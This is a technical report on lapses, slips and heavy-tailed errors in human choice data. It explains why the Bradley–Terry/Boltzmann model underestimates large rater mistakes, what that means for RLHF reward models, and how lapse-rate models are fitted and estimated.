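# Lapses, slips and heavy-tailed errors in human choice data

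## What does the Boltzmann model say about large mistakes?

Choice data are records of what people picked from a set of options, such as which brand a shopper bought or which of two computer-written answers a paid rater marked as better. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use them to infer what people value. But people also pick things they do not want, so anyone making this inference needs a model of how often that happens and when. Most models in use treat errors as common when the options are almost equally good and extremely rare when one is far better. Some errors do not follow that pattern, because a person who looks away, misreads the question or hits the wrong button can choose a much worse option even when the right choice is obvious. Lapses, slips and heavy-tailed errors are three ways of describing these large mistakes.

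Large mistakes matter for AI because developers train language models partly on human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a system's outputs, a program fits a function called a reward model to their judgements, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that score well on that function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reviews the method. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to teach a simulated robot a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. Their contractors compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. Each contractor judged several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, typically taking three to five seconds per answer, so some wrong clicks are close to certain.

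A rater compares two answers to the question "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" One answer gives 100 degrees Celsius and the other gives 50. The rater knows that the first is better and means to click on it, but clicks on the second. The data set now records the wrong answer as the preferred one, and nothing marks the choice as a misclick.

### From values to choice probabilities

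The Boltzmann model, which economists call logit and computer scientists often call softmax, assigns each option a number for how much the chooser values it. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how closely choices follow values. Every option is equally likely when β is zero, and the chooser takes the best option almost every time when β is large. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) described many kinds of behaviour as Boltzmann choices from some set of options, including demonstrations, physical corrections and even switching a robot off.

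With two options the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Its early users worked mostly in food technology, marketing research and sport, according to Bradley's own review, *Paired Comparisons*. The original version, which *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) sets out, gives each player a positive ability w, and player i beats player j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j). A player with ability 3 therefore beats a player with ability 1 three times in four. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference. If value is the logarithm of ability, the probability that the better option wins is

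1/(1 + exp(−d)),

where d is the difference in value, multiplied by β if the values are on some other scale. This d is the value gap: how much better one option is than the other for the chooser, in units of the choice noise. The noise scale is 1/β. Doubling every value and halving β leaves all the probabilities as they were, so choices alone cannot reveal the two separately. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, estimating β takes a known reward to calibrate against. Measuring the gap in noise units avoids the difficulty.

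The noise can be read more concretely as random error in how the chooser perceives each option's value. The chooser takes whichever option looks best, and if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities take exactly the Boltzmann form. The chooser picks "50" over "100" only if the error on "50" exceeds the error on "100" by more than the gap between their values. When the gap is large, that requires an extreme draw, and extreme Gumbel draws are exponentially rare. The misclick in the example involved no such draw, because the rater perceived both values correctly.

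The link function turns the gap in value between two options into a probability of choosing the better one. Kaufmann and colleagues list two minimal requirements: the probability must rise with the gap, and the chances of choosing A over B and B over A must sum to one. The logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model meets both, as does the normal curve of Thurstone's 1927 model, under which large errors become rare even faster. A curve that approached 0.95 instead of 1 as the gap grew would also meet them. Choosing the logistic curve therefore adds the assumption that large mistakes become exponentially rare.

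People have decent reasons for choosing the Boltzmann curve. Its formula and gradient are simple, which makes it easy to fit. Jeon and colleagues also derived the Boltzmann rule as the maximum-entropy distribution for a chooser whose expected reward falls short of the best by a fixed amount, which means it assumes as little as possible beyond that average shortfall. Large mistakes are very unlikely under this rule because each one uses up much of the permitted shortfall, a limit that doesn't apply to misclicks.

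All of this is still relevant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents Bradley–Terry as the standard framework for learning from pairwise preferences, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the most common training objective for reward models is based on Bradley–Terry.

### How fast the errors vanish

The probability of choosing the worse option is 1/(1 + exp(d)), which gives these values:

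| Value gap (d) | Probability of choosing the worse option | Wrong choices per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 26,894 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 11,920 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 669 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 4.5 |

Once the gap is larger than about 3, each additional unit cuts the error rate to a little over a third of its previous value. If the two answers about boiling water are 10 units apart, the model predicts one wrong click in about 22,000 comparisons. At five seconds per comparison, that is one error in roughly thirty hours of uninterrupted clicking.

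A larger noise scale cannot raise the model's predicted rate of large mistakes without also raising its predicted rate of small ones. As an invented example, suppose eleven answers are ranked, each one noise unit better than the one below it. Raters comparing neighbours pick the worse answer 27% of the time, as the model predicts for a gap of 1. The top and bottom answers are 10 units apart, so the model predicts that raters will almost never confuse them. Now suppose that the same raters sometimes misclick or lose attention, and get this comparison wrong 2% of the time. That is about 440 times the rate in the table. Raising the noise until the model predicts 2% shrinks the total gap to 3.9 units and the gap between neighbours to 0.39. The model then predicts that raters will choose the worse neighbour 40% of the time, instead of the observed 27%.

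With only two answers, the Boltzmann model can fit a 2% error rate with a gap of 3.9 between their values. The misfit appears when many comparisons involve the same values, as they normally do for a reward model, because it scores every answer with one function.

For this reason, Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley–Terry formula. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater responds at random, which with two options means a wrong choice at least 5% of the time. They explained that human raters have a constant probability of error that does not fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. They offered this as a conceptual point, and the round figure of 10% seems to be a working assumption.

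Researchers who study perception have more direct grounds for the same step, because they can make trials so easy that an attentive person should never fail, and people still fail some of them. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* explains that these failures make the curve relating the stimulus to the response flatten out short of perfect performance, and that a model that ignores this may misjudge how sensitive the observer is. Highly trained observers can make almost no such errors, while complicated tasks tend to make them more common. Studies of value-based choice have borrowed the idea. In *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making*, where people weighed money against pain, the model had one parameter for noise that depends on the value difference and another for inattention and erroneous responses.

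*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* points out that guesses look like poor judgement if the model has no second parameter to account for them, but that adding one can make poor judgement look like guessing. The ladder gives some protection against this when the data cover both close and obvious comparisons, because a flat error rate then looks quite different from one that falls steeply. When nearly all the comparisons are close, the data do little to distinguish the two.

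The Bradley–Terry model's problem with large mistakes is the shape of its link function at large reward gaps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists four assumptions the model makes: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two rewards matters, and judgements are independent across pairs. Critics have challenged all four, but a rater could satisfy every one and still misclick on 2% of obvious pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the model a "local approximation to a complex feedback process", and it may be a good one for reward gaps of 1 or 2.

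### Slips, memory lapses, misreadings and mistakes

Whether an error belongs in the exponential tail depends on what caused it. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. He did not count errors in the decision itself as slips. He worked from roughly 1,000 incidents. In one, a photographer who wanted to switch off the exposure meter pressed the shutter button, and in another, a typist reaching for the tab key hit the space bar. Norman traced slips to failures in forming the intention, in activating the learned routines that carry it out, or in triggering those routines at the right moment. Habit often causes slips. A rater who has clicked "left" on thirty pairs in a row may well click it on the thirty-first without meaning to.

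Reason (1990) made a similar distinction in *Performance levels and error types*. In slips and lapses, the action departs from the intention because execution or memory has failed. In mistakes, the action may go to plan, but the plan is wrong because the person has misapplied a rule or lacks the knowledge the situation demands. In his later chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while a junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease calls for a different dose has made a mistake. The chapter also covers failures of recognition, such as a train driver seeing a red signal as green because it has always been green at that spot.

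All of these can happen to the rater comparing the two answers about boiling water, and they relate to the value gap in different ways. The misclick is a slip, and its likelihood depends on things like the size and placement of the buttons. If the telephone rings and the rater forgets which side the good answer was on, that is a memory lapse, and its likelihood doesn't depend on the quality of the answers either.

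A rater who misreads the instruction as "pick the worse answer" will choose wrongly however large the gap in value between the answers. Raters are more likely to overlook a single "not" when two answers are worded almost alike, but such answers can still differ greatly in value, as two sets of instructions for taking a medicine might. Misreadings can therefore produce some of the largest mistakes in the data.

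Mistaken judgement comes closest to what the Boltzmann model describes. Raters err often when two answers are close in quality and hard to tell apart, and less often when one is much better. But a rater who sincerely believes that water boils at 50 degrees will choose the wrong answer every time, and neither a larger noise scale nor an allowance for misclicks describes that. Raters also share biases. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that they favour assertive answers over factual ones, since facts are hard to check without help. Systematic errors like these are a large part of the complaint in Lindner and El-Assady (2022), *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, which calls for models that vary with the person and the context and change over time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that noisy rationality cannot cover all the ways in which people fail to act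 optimally, so a better model of the error tail would not be enough to answer either paper.

Reason uses "lapse" for a failure of memory, which is internal, and "slip" for an error that shows in what a person does. Statisticians use "lapse" more broadly, as this report does from here on, to mean a choice made without regard to the options, whatever the cause. A misclick is strictly a little different, because it reverses a choice that the rater did think about, while a rater who is not looking picks at random and is right half the time. With two options, these errors look the same in the data, because random responding on 10% of comparisons produces the same probabilities as reversing 5% of the labels.

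James Reason calls it a myth that errors come out of the blue, and argues that they take recurrent, predictable forms. A constant error rate is compatible with this, up to a point. It requires only that the causes of the errors, such as fatigue, habit or a badly placed button, have little to do with how far apart the options are in value.

Researchers have replaced the exponential tail in three main ways. Lapse-rate models assume that people ignore the options in some share of their choices, which keeps the error rate above a constant minimum. Economists add a tremble, a small probability that someone who has decided on one action takes another. Heavy-tailed models keep a single source of noise but give it a slowly falling tail, as in the Cauchy and Student-t distributions, so large mistakes still become rarer as the gap in value between the options widens, but far more gradually than in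 the Boltzmann model.

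## How often do people make large mistakes, and do high stakes prevent them?

Ordinary choice data rarely show how often people make large mistakes. When a shopper takes the more expensive of two similar jars of coffee, nobody else can tell whether the shopper liked it better, misjudged it or grabbed the wrong one. Researchers avoid this problem by asking questions whose right answer is beyond doubt and counting how many people miss them. Most of these researchers wanted to screen participants or check a questionnaire, so the figures are scattered across several fields and seldom measure the same thing.

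### Easy questions in perception experiments

An experimenter cannot tell from the data alone whether a wrong answer came from inattention, as *Psychophysical measurements in children* points out. The usual remedy is to mix in very easy questions, called catch trials. In *Psychophysics with children*, Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018) gave catch trials to 19 adults and 70 children aged six to nine. Participants watched two patches of moving dots, presented as stars passing a rocket's window, and decided which patch moved faster. On catch trials, one patch moved more than five times as fast as the other.

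About half the participants (52%) made no errors on these trials, and most of the others got one or two wrong out of 16. The youngest children made the most errors and the adults the fewest, and the errors came throughout the session. One wrong answer in 16 is an error rate of about 6%, which with two options corresponds to a lapse rate of 12.5%. But 16 trials give only a rough estimate of a person's error rate. Even a perfect score doesn't establish a rate of zero, because someone who errs on 2% of easy trials still has a 72% chance of getting all 16 right.

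Manning and colleagues also warn that a child might have forgotten how to respond or lost interest. The children cannot have pressed the wrong key themselves, because they spoke or pointed and the experimenter pressed the key.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) reported a very low error rate in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*. They compared AI systems with people at judging which object on a table a person in a photograph was looking at. They recruited 59 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and gave each of them 45 test questions and seven attention checks, which showed only two objects, set far apart. Some people failed at least one check. Those who passed all seven had an error rate of about 0.7% on other questions that were just as easy.

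Selecting people who pass the checks lowers the error rate, even though that rate is measured on different questions. Someone who gets 0.7% of easy questions wrong has a 95% chance of passing seven checks, while someone who clicks at random has less than a 1% chance. In a hypothetical group where four people in five miss 0.5% of easy questions and the fifth misses 20%, the average error rate is 4.4%. Among those who pass seven checks, it is 1.5%, because the checks remove most of the careless people.

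The 0.7% error rate therefore describes careful participants, and the rate for all 59 was probably higher. It may also be based on only a few errors, since one wrong answer in 143 would give the same figure. Some of the errors may be misperceptions of a small photograph, which a model of perceptual noise would account for.

### Dominated options in surveys

Health economists often use discrete choice experiments, surveys that ask people to choose between hypothetical options, such as two treatments that differ in cost, waiting time and side effects. Many of these surveys include a pair in which one option is at least as good as the other on every feature and better on at least one. Respondents who have read the question and share the researchers' view of what is better should not choose the worse option, which is called dominated.

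*Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 such surveys published in 2015. Only 28 included a dominance test, and researchers supplied the results for 14 of those. Between 0% and 21% of respondents chose the dominated option, depending on the survey. In the survey with the 21% rate, neither option actually dominated the other. Without that survey, the review puts the failure rate between 0% and 10%.

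Rates in other surveys are mostly similar, though some are higher. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, 3% of pharmacy students, 5% of medical students, 6% of laboratory students and 8% of nursing students chose a dominated option. *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences* reports pass rates of just over 78% on each of two practice tasks, so more than a fifth of people may have failed each one, perhaps because they were still learning how the survey worked. Healthcare Economist's *Respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments* (2026) puts the rate at 10–20% of people, citing a 2019 study by Johnson and colleagues.

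The percentage of people who make at least one error rises with the number of choices each person faces, even if the percentage of choices that are errors stays the same. If everyone errs independently on 3% of easy choices, 3% of people will choose the dominated option in a survey with one dominated pair, but 14% will do so at least once in a survey with five.

Tervonen and colleagues also used the values fitted to each survey to calculate how often the Boltzmann model predicts respondents will choose the dominated option, and compared this with how often they did. If the model left out large mistakes, respondents should have failed more often than predicted. They did so in only two of 14 cases. They failed less often than predicted in seven, and there was no clear difference in the other five.

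This counts against the view that the Boltzmann model badly underestimates large mistakes, but the comparison is a weak test. The highest predicted failure rate was 49%, which no plausible lapse rate could exceed. It came from a survey whose estimated values were so uncertain that the model treated the dominated option as nearly as good as the other. Any lapses elsewhere in a survey would also have shrunk its fitted values and so raised the predicted failure rate.

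The two models give clearly different predictions only when the fitted gap is large. The gap was large in one of the two exceptions, a survey by Marshall and colleagues in which the model predicted hardly any failures but more occurred. Tervonen and colleagues suggest that respondents who answered the other questions consistently were not paying attention to the one they failed. A lapse rate would produce this pattern, though this is only one survey.

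Choosing a dominated option is not necessarily a lapse. Tervonen and colleagues give the example of respondents who take a higher price as a sign of better care. *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* (2022) found dominance tests unreliable for screening respondents, so a single failure is weak evidence about the person who made it. According to *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, researchers have not agreed on how many failed tests make someone's answers unusable.

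### Attention checks among online workers

Online workers are closer to the people who rate AI outputs, and many surveys test whether they are reading. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* gave four attention checks to three groups of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About 20% of each group failed at least one check. Workers failed about 8% of all checks in two of the groups and 10% in the third, which consisted of inexperienced workers.

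Much of that seems to come from the wording of the checks. One check simply told people to select "Satisfied", and only 1.2% of the standard group and 4.3% of the inexperienced group got it wrong.

The failures were also very unevenly spread across workers. In the standard group, 1.9% of workers failed all four checks. If every worker had missed each check independently 8% of the time, about four in 100,000 would have failed all four. A few people were apparently not reading at all, while most of the others made an occasional error or none. Screening can fairly easily remove people who don't read, but it does little about occasional misclicks by people who are normally careful.

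*Does Stigmatized Social Risk Lead to Denialism?*, a survey of 1,946 people in the United States, used three types of check. People most often failed one near the end, where the last line of a ten-line grid told them to select "not likely" and 13% skipped it or chose something else. Earlier, about 7% picked the wrong one of two statements about a text they had just read. If all of them were guessing, about as many others guessed right, so the lapse rate would be about 14%. The grid line had five possible answers, so someone clicking at random would pass it only a fifth of the time. Failure rates from different checks therefore aren't comparable until they are adjusted for chance.

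Where the easy question has two options, its error rate corresponds to a value gap at which the Bradley–Terry model would predict the same number of errors:

| Easy choice | Wrong answers | Equivalent value gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction, people who passed all seven checks (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.7% | 5.0 |
| Speed of moving dots, a participant with one error in 16 catch trials (Manning and colleagues) | about 6% | 2.7 |
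| Dominated option, Ugandan nursing students (*Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*) | 8% | 2.4 |
| Statement about a text just read (*Does Stigmatized Social Risk Lead to Denialism?*) | about 7% | 2.6 |

These gaps are small for questions that researchers chose because the answer was obvious. The model predicts an error rate of 6% when the two options are 2.7 units apart, but about 0.25% when they are 6 units apart. It is hard to tell from these studies whether people's errors fall by that much, since none of them varied the gap among questions that were all easy.

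None of these studies measured misclicks by people comparing AI answers. An error rate of about 1% on obvious pairs seems a reasonable guess for raters who have passed some screening, and several per cent for unscreened raters.

### Why disagreement between raters is not a lapse rate

Developers of AI systems often have a more convenient number, which is how often two raters disagree about the same pair of answers. Most of this disagreement may have nothing to do with lapses, so the number may be a poor measure of error.

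Two raters who each reverse 2% of their choices on obvious pairs will disagree on about 4% of those pairs. If two raters never lapse but the answers they compare are only one noise unit apart, the Bradley–Terry model has each of them choosing the worse answer 27% of the time, so they disagree on 39% of such pairs. A rater shown the same close pair twice would often reverse their own choice. This may be why Johnson, Yang and Reed, in *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, found that stability, which is usually tested by repeating a question, had the highest failure rate of the tests they collected from 55 data sets.

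Raters also want different things. If 70% of them prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, two raters picked at random will disagree 42% of the time about which of two answers is better when the answers differ only in length, even if neither rater is careless or unsure.

If slips caused all the disagreement in a data set with 30% disagreement, the flip rate would be 18%, or the lapse rate 37%. Most error rates measured on easy questions are well below 18%. The 18% is still a useful ceiling if raters slip independently and about equally often. It does not limit errors that raters share, because raters agree perfectly when an ambiguous instruction leads them all to pick the worse answer.

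### Do errors disappear when they become expensive?

The Boltzmann model predicts that errors fall sharply as stakes rise, if the value of a right answer is proportional to the money it earns and the noise stays the same. Raising the pay a hundredfold then makes every value gap a hundred times larger. For example, a choice that people get wrong 47.5% of the time has a value gap of 0.1. After the pay rise, the gap is 10, and people should get it wrong about once in 22,000 attempts.

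Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, gave reasoning problems to 1,236 students in Nairobi. The students first answered two questions with no bonus on offer. For the next two, the researchers randomly assigned each session a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings for a correct answer. The larger bonus was 100 times the smaller one and more than the median student's monthly income.

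The problems were well known for leading people to wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. People are tempted to answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. In others, students had to work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, or estimate a quantity after seeing an irrelevant number.

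Students with the large bonus spent 39% longer on each question than students with the small bonus, who took no longer than they had with no bonus. But the large bonus improved accuracy only a little. On the bat-and-ball problem and a similar one, correct answers rose from 38% to 48%. On the probability and card problems, the changes ranged from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 7, and the researchers could not distinguish any of them from zero. The irrelevant number shifted estimates about as much as before. Even with a month's income at stake, students got between 40% and 90% of answers wrong, depending on the task.

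Enke and colleagues also asked 68 economists and economics students for forecasts, and they predicted larger improvements than the study found. On average, they expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

So people can make large errors even when the stakes are very high, but these errors were mostly not lapses. A student who believes that the ball costs 10 shillings expects to earn the bonus by answering 10, and a bigger bonus gives that student more reason to give that answer. The Boltzmann model can accommodate this if its values are the ones the student perceives, but it fails if an analyst assumes that people get closer to the truth when a correct answer pays more.

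For lapses, the response times may be more relevant than the accuracy. People who spend 39% longer on a question are presumably less likely to misread it or look away, and the problems on which accuracy improved were ones where a quick check exposes the wrong answer. High stakes may well reduce lapses on easy questions. Testing this would require offering a month's income for passing an attention check, which Enke and colleagues did not do.

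Some slips happen even when the stakes are high. In December 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo meant to sell one share of J-Com for 610,000 yen but entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at one yen each. The firm lost about 40 billion yen. Cases like this become famous because they are costly, and nobody counts the orders that traders enter correctly, so we can't use them to estimate how often such errors happen.

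The layout of a form can cause slips too. In the 2000 US presidential election, Palm Beach County in Florida used a ballot that listed candidates on two facing pages, with a single column of punch holes between them. Al Gore's name came second on the left-hand page, but the second hole was for Pat Buchanan, whose name was on the right. Wand and colleagues (2001) concluded in *The Butterfly Did It* that more than 2,000 Democratic voters chose Buchanan by mistake. Buchanan's share of the vote was four times as high on election-day ballots as on the county's absentee ballots, which did not have this layout. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency.

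Many of those voters presumably saw a very large difference between Gore and Buchanan but still punched the wrong hole. Raters are in a similar position. A wrong click has the same consequences for the rater, usually none, whether the two answers are limericks of similar quality or safe and dangerous instructions for taking a medicine. A large value gap can make the better answer easier to recognise, but it gives the rater no extra reason to check which button they are about to press.

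## How does a lapse-rate model work, and how is the rate estimated?

A lapse-rate model assumes that most of the time people compare the options and choose as the Boltzmann model describes, but that they sometimes pick at random. The lapse rate, ε, is the fraction of choices made at random. Perception researchers have worked out most of the details.

### Building the model

Suppose that an experimenter shows a faint flash in one of two time intervals and asks an observer which interval contained it. The curve that relates the strength of the flash to the share of correct answers is called the psychometric function. Wichmann and Hill (2001) use this general form:

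P(correct) = guess rate + (1 − guess rate − lapse rate) × F(stimulus)

F describes perception alone. It is 0 when the flash is invisible and approaches 1 when the flash is so bright that anyone looking would see it. An observer who sees nothing is still right half the time, so the guess rate is 0.5. As F approaches 1, the formula approaches 1 minus the lapse rate, which is the best performance the observer can reach however bright the flash.

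For preferences, the value gap d takes the place of the stimulus. The Bradley–Terry probability, 1/(1 + exp(−d)), already includes the half of the answers that a person gets right by chance, so F is that probability doubled, minus one. Putting this into the formula with a guess rate of 0.5, and writing the loss at the top as ε/2, gives

P(better) = ε/2 + (1 − ε)/(1 + exp(−d)).

The same expression follows more directly from the two ways of choosing. With probability 1 − ε the person compares the options and follows the Bradley–Terry model, and with probability ε they pick at random and are right half the time. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016) prove in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* that the stretched curve and the mixture with random guessing are equivalent.

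With a lapse rate of 4%, errors fall at first almost as they do in the Bradley–Terry model and then level off at 2%:

| Value gap (d) | Wrong choices per 100,000, no lapses | Wrong choices per 100,000, ε = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 26,894 | 27,818 |
| 2 | 11,920 | 13,443 |
| 5 | 669 | 2,643 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 2,004 |

Lapses add few errors when the options are close, because comparing nearly equal options is not much more accurate than guessing. Lapses cause more than half of the errors once the gap between the options exceeds about 3.9.

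The lapse-rate model can fit the ladder of eleven answers from the first section. With a lapse rate of 4% and a gap of 1.05 between neighbours, it gives both the 27% error rate between neighbours and the 2% error rate between the top and bottom answers.

Researchers use "lapse rate" for two quantities that differ by a factor of two. In *Psychophysical measurements in children*, a lapse rate ε of 5% means that the observer guesses on 5% of trials, so performance levels off at 97.5%. Wichmann and Hill use the term for the drop in the ceiling, which would be 2.5% for the same observer. With two options, their quantity equals ε/2. It also equals the flip rate ρ, because reversing a share ρ of the labels gives a choice probability of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)/(1 + exp(−d)), which levels off at 1 − ρ. So ε is twice the flip rate. The discussion below uses "lapse rate" for ε and "ceiling error" for Wichmann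 and Hill's quantity.

The factor of two holds only for choices between two options. Someone who picks at random among four options is wrong three times in four, so a lapse rate of 10% produces a ceiling error of 7.5%.

### What one lapse does to a fitted curve

Researchers usually fit these models by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. In practice, they maximize the sum of the log probabilities of the choices. A choice that the model gives a probability near zero adds a large negative number to this sum, so even one such choice can strongly distort the parameter estimates.

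Wichmann and Hill describe a hypothetical observer who completes 50 trials at each of six stimulus strengths. The observer makes no errors in the first 49 trials at the strongest level, and the curve fitted to the data so far has a slope of 1.045. On the last trial the observer blinks, has to guess and guesses wrong. Refitting the curve without allowing for lapses gives a slope of 0.560, so one answer in 300 has cut the estimate almost in half.

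Under the first curve, the chance of an error at that level was about 3 in a million billion. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, the fit can make the error more probable only by flattening the whole curve. The flattened curve predicts errors on about 7% of trials at the strongest level, although the observer made errors on only 2%. When Wichmann and Hill let the ceiling vary, they got a slope of 1.062 and a ceiling error of 1.4%.

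They placed that last stimulus unusually far from the others and acknowledged that the example might look exaggerated, so they also ran 672,000 simulated experiments. Each had six stimulus levels, with 20 to 160 trials per level. They used seven different spacings of the levels, varied the ceiling error from 0 to 5%, and fitted each data set with and without an allowance for lapses.

Fitting the curve with the lapse rate fixed at zero biased the estimated slope by up to 30%, always making the curve too shallow. The threshold, the stimulus strength at which F reaches one half, was off by up to about 8% of the range of stimuli. The bias was worst when the experiment included very easy stimuli, for which F was above 0.9. In a preference model, a curve that is too shallow means the fitted values are too close together.

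With more data, the bias stayed about the same size while the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value. With 960 trials, the true value was frequently outside the 95% interval.

Wichmann and Hill recommend estimating the ceiling error along with the other parameters but confining it to the range from 0 to 0.06, which corresponds to a lapse rate of at most 12%. They suggest encouraging, or possibly replacing, an observer who really exceeds that limit. The limit also guards against high estimates that aren't caused by inattention, which can arise when the experiment includes no easy trials. They found that this method gave essentially unbiased thresholds and slopes for all seven spacings with 480 or more trials. With 120 trials, the slopes were slightly too steep. Letting the ceiling error vary from block to block made no noticeable difference.

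The estimates of the ceiling error were poor. Lapses are rare, and only those on easy trials can be detected, so each fit relied on a handful of errors. This did not matter to Wichmann and Hill, who wanted thresholds and slopes and needed the extra parameter only to protect those estimates from lapses. Someone who wants to know the raters' error rate, or to apply it to another data set, needs a better estimate.

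### Why the placement of the questions matters

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated this work and confirmed that ignoring lapses biases the estimates. But when he let the lapse rate vary as Wichmann and Hill suggested, he found, contrary to their findings, that significant and systematic bias remained in both thresholds and slopes. In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, he adds that the bias was especially bad when an adaptive method chose the stimuli. These methods choose each question based on earlier answers, usually to home in on the threshold, so they ask few questions easy enough to expose a lapse.

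*Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a page from the Palamedes Toolbox, a curve-fitting package that Prins co-wrote, shows how little information choice data can contain about the lapse rate. In its example, a simulated observer who never lapses answers 3,000 questions, 600 at each of five levels. Even at the easiest level, this observer should be right only about 87% of the time. The best-fitting curve had a lapse rate of 6.6% and a slope of 1.27, when the true values were 0 and 1. Curves with lapse rates of 0 and 10% fitted almost equally well. The three curves were virtually identical over the range of levels tested and separated only at easier levels.

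The example also suggests why estimation errors need not average out. If the true lapse rate is zero, any error in the estimate must be upward, because a rate can't be negative. When the fit attributes some of the observer's mistakes to lapses that never happened, it makes the observer seem more sensitive than they are, and the estimated slope is too steep. The slopes that Wichmann and Hill estimated from 120 trials were also too steep.

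Prins's conclusion seems the safer one for experiments without easy questions. It gives reason to doubt that adding a lapse-rate parameter can make up for leaving those questions out. But it doesn't justify assuming that nobody lapses, which both he and Wichmann and Hill found to cause bias.

### Which choices reveal the lapse rate

The same trade-off affects preference data. Suppose that one group of raters never lapses, and a second group lapses on 10% of choices but is otherwise 13.5% more sensitive to differences in value. They would make these errors:

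| Value gap for the first group | First group, no lapses | Second group, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 37.6% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 5.1% |

At a gap of 0.5, each group would need to make roughly 520,000 comparisons for the difference between their error rates to reach twice its standard error. At a gap of 6, a hundred comparisons from each would usually be enough, since the first group would probably make no errors and the second about five.

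For small gaps, the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly a straight line, and the probability of choosing the better option is close to 1/2 + (1 − ε)d/4, where ε is the lapse rate and d is the value gap. This probability depends only on the product (1 − ε)d, so a higher lapse rate with a larger gap can produce the same choices. The two can be estimated separately only where the gaps are large enough for the curve to bend towards its ceiling.

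Preference data pose a further difficulty. In an experiment with flashes, the experimenter sets the brightness, but the value gap between two answers has to be estimated from the same choices as the lapse rate. If 2% of raters choose the worse answer in a single pair, the gap could be 3.9 with no lapses, 4.6 with a lapse rate of 2%, or enormous with a lapse rate of 4%. Having more raters judge that pair could not show which combination is right. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) makes the general point that when each part of such a mixture has only a constant and no explanatory variables, infinitely many sets of parameters fit the data equally well.

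Lapses can be distinguished from other errors because the same values appear in many comparisons. In the ladder example, the choices between neighbours imply that the top and bottom answers are about ten units apart, so errors on that pair must be lapses. But this inference depends on accurate fitted values. If a reward model wrongly scores two answers far apart, raters who sensibly disagree with it will look inattentive.

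An error on the easiest question in a data set isn't necessarily a lapse either. If the largest gap is 3, raters who never lapse will still get that question wrong 4.7% of the time. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* therefore counts errors as lapses only if they remain where the curve flattens, and adds lapse parameters to the model only when a statistical comparison of the fits justifies them. In an experiment on mouse vision, *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* estimated the lapse rate from flashes about 16 times as intense as those used to find the threshold.

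The surest way to measure the rate is to include many questions that everyone should get right. If nobody errs on 300 of them, the error rate is probably below 1%. Measuring an error rate of 1% to within about half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 1,600 questions.

### Fixing, bounding or sharing the rate

Most data sets contain far fewer easy questions than that, so researchers have to assume something about the rate. The simplest approach is to fix it in advance. *Fitting the psychometric function* describes fixing it at zero or a small constant as the usual practice, and criticizes researchers for often failing to check whether the value is right.

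Fixing the lapse rate ε at any nonzero constant is much better than fixing it at zero. *Fitting psychometric functions*, a methods note from the vision scientist Jenny Read's website, describes a person judging whether an object is nearer or farther than a reference. The person's true threshold is about 0.2 arcminutes of disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' views that gives an impression of depth. In one of ten trials at 5 arcminutes, 25 times the threshold, the person pressed the wrong button. With no allowance for lapses, the computer rounds the probability of that error to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity (the exact logarithm is about −317). The fit then has to overestimate the threshold enormously to account for that one error. With ε fixed at 0.01, the probability of the error is at least 0.005, whose logarithm is −5.3, so the trials near the threshold determine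 the result, as they should.

Read's note reports that any lapse rate from 0.0005 to 0.05 gives similar thresholds, probably because almost all of the protection comes from having a nonzero rate. Increasing the rate from zero to 0.0005 raises the log-probability of the error from about −317 to −8.3, and increasing it further to 0.05 raises the log-probability only to −3.7.
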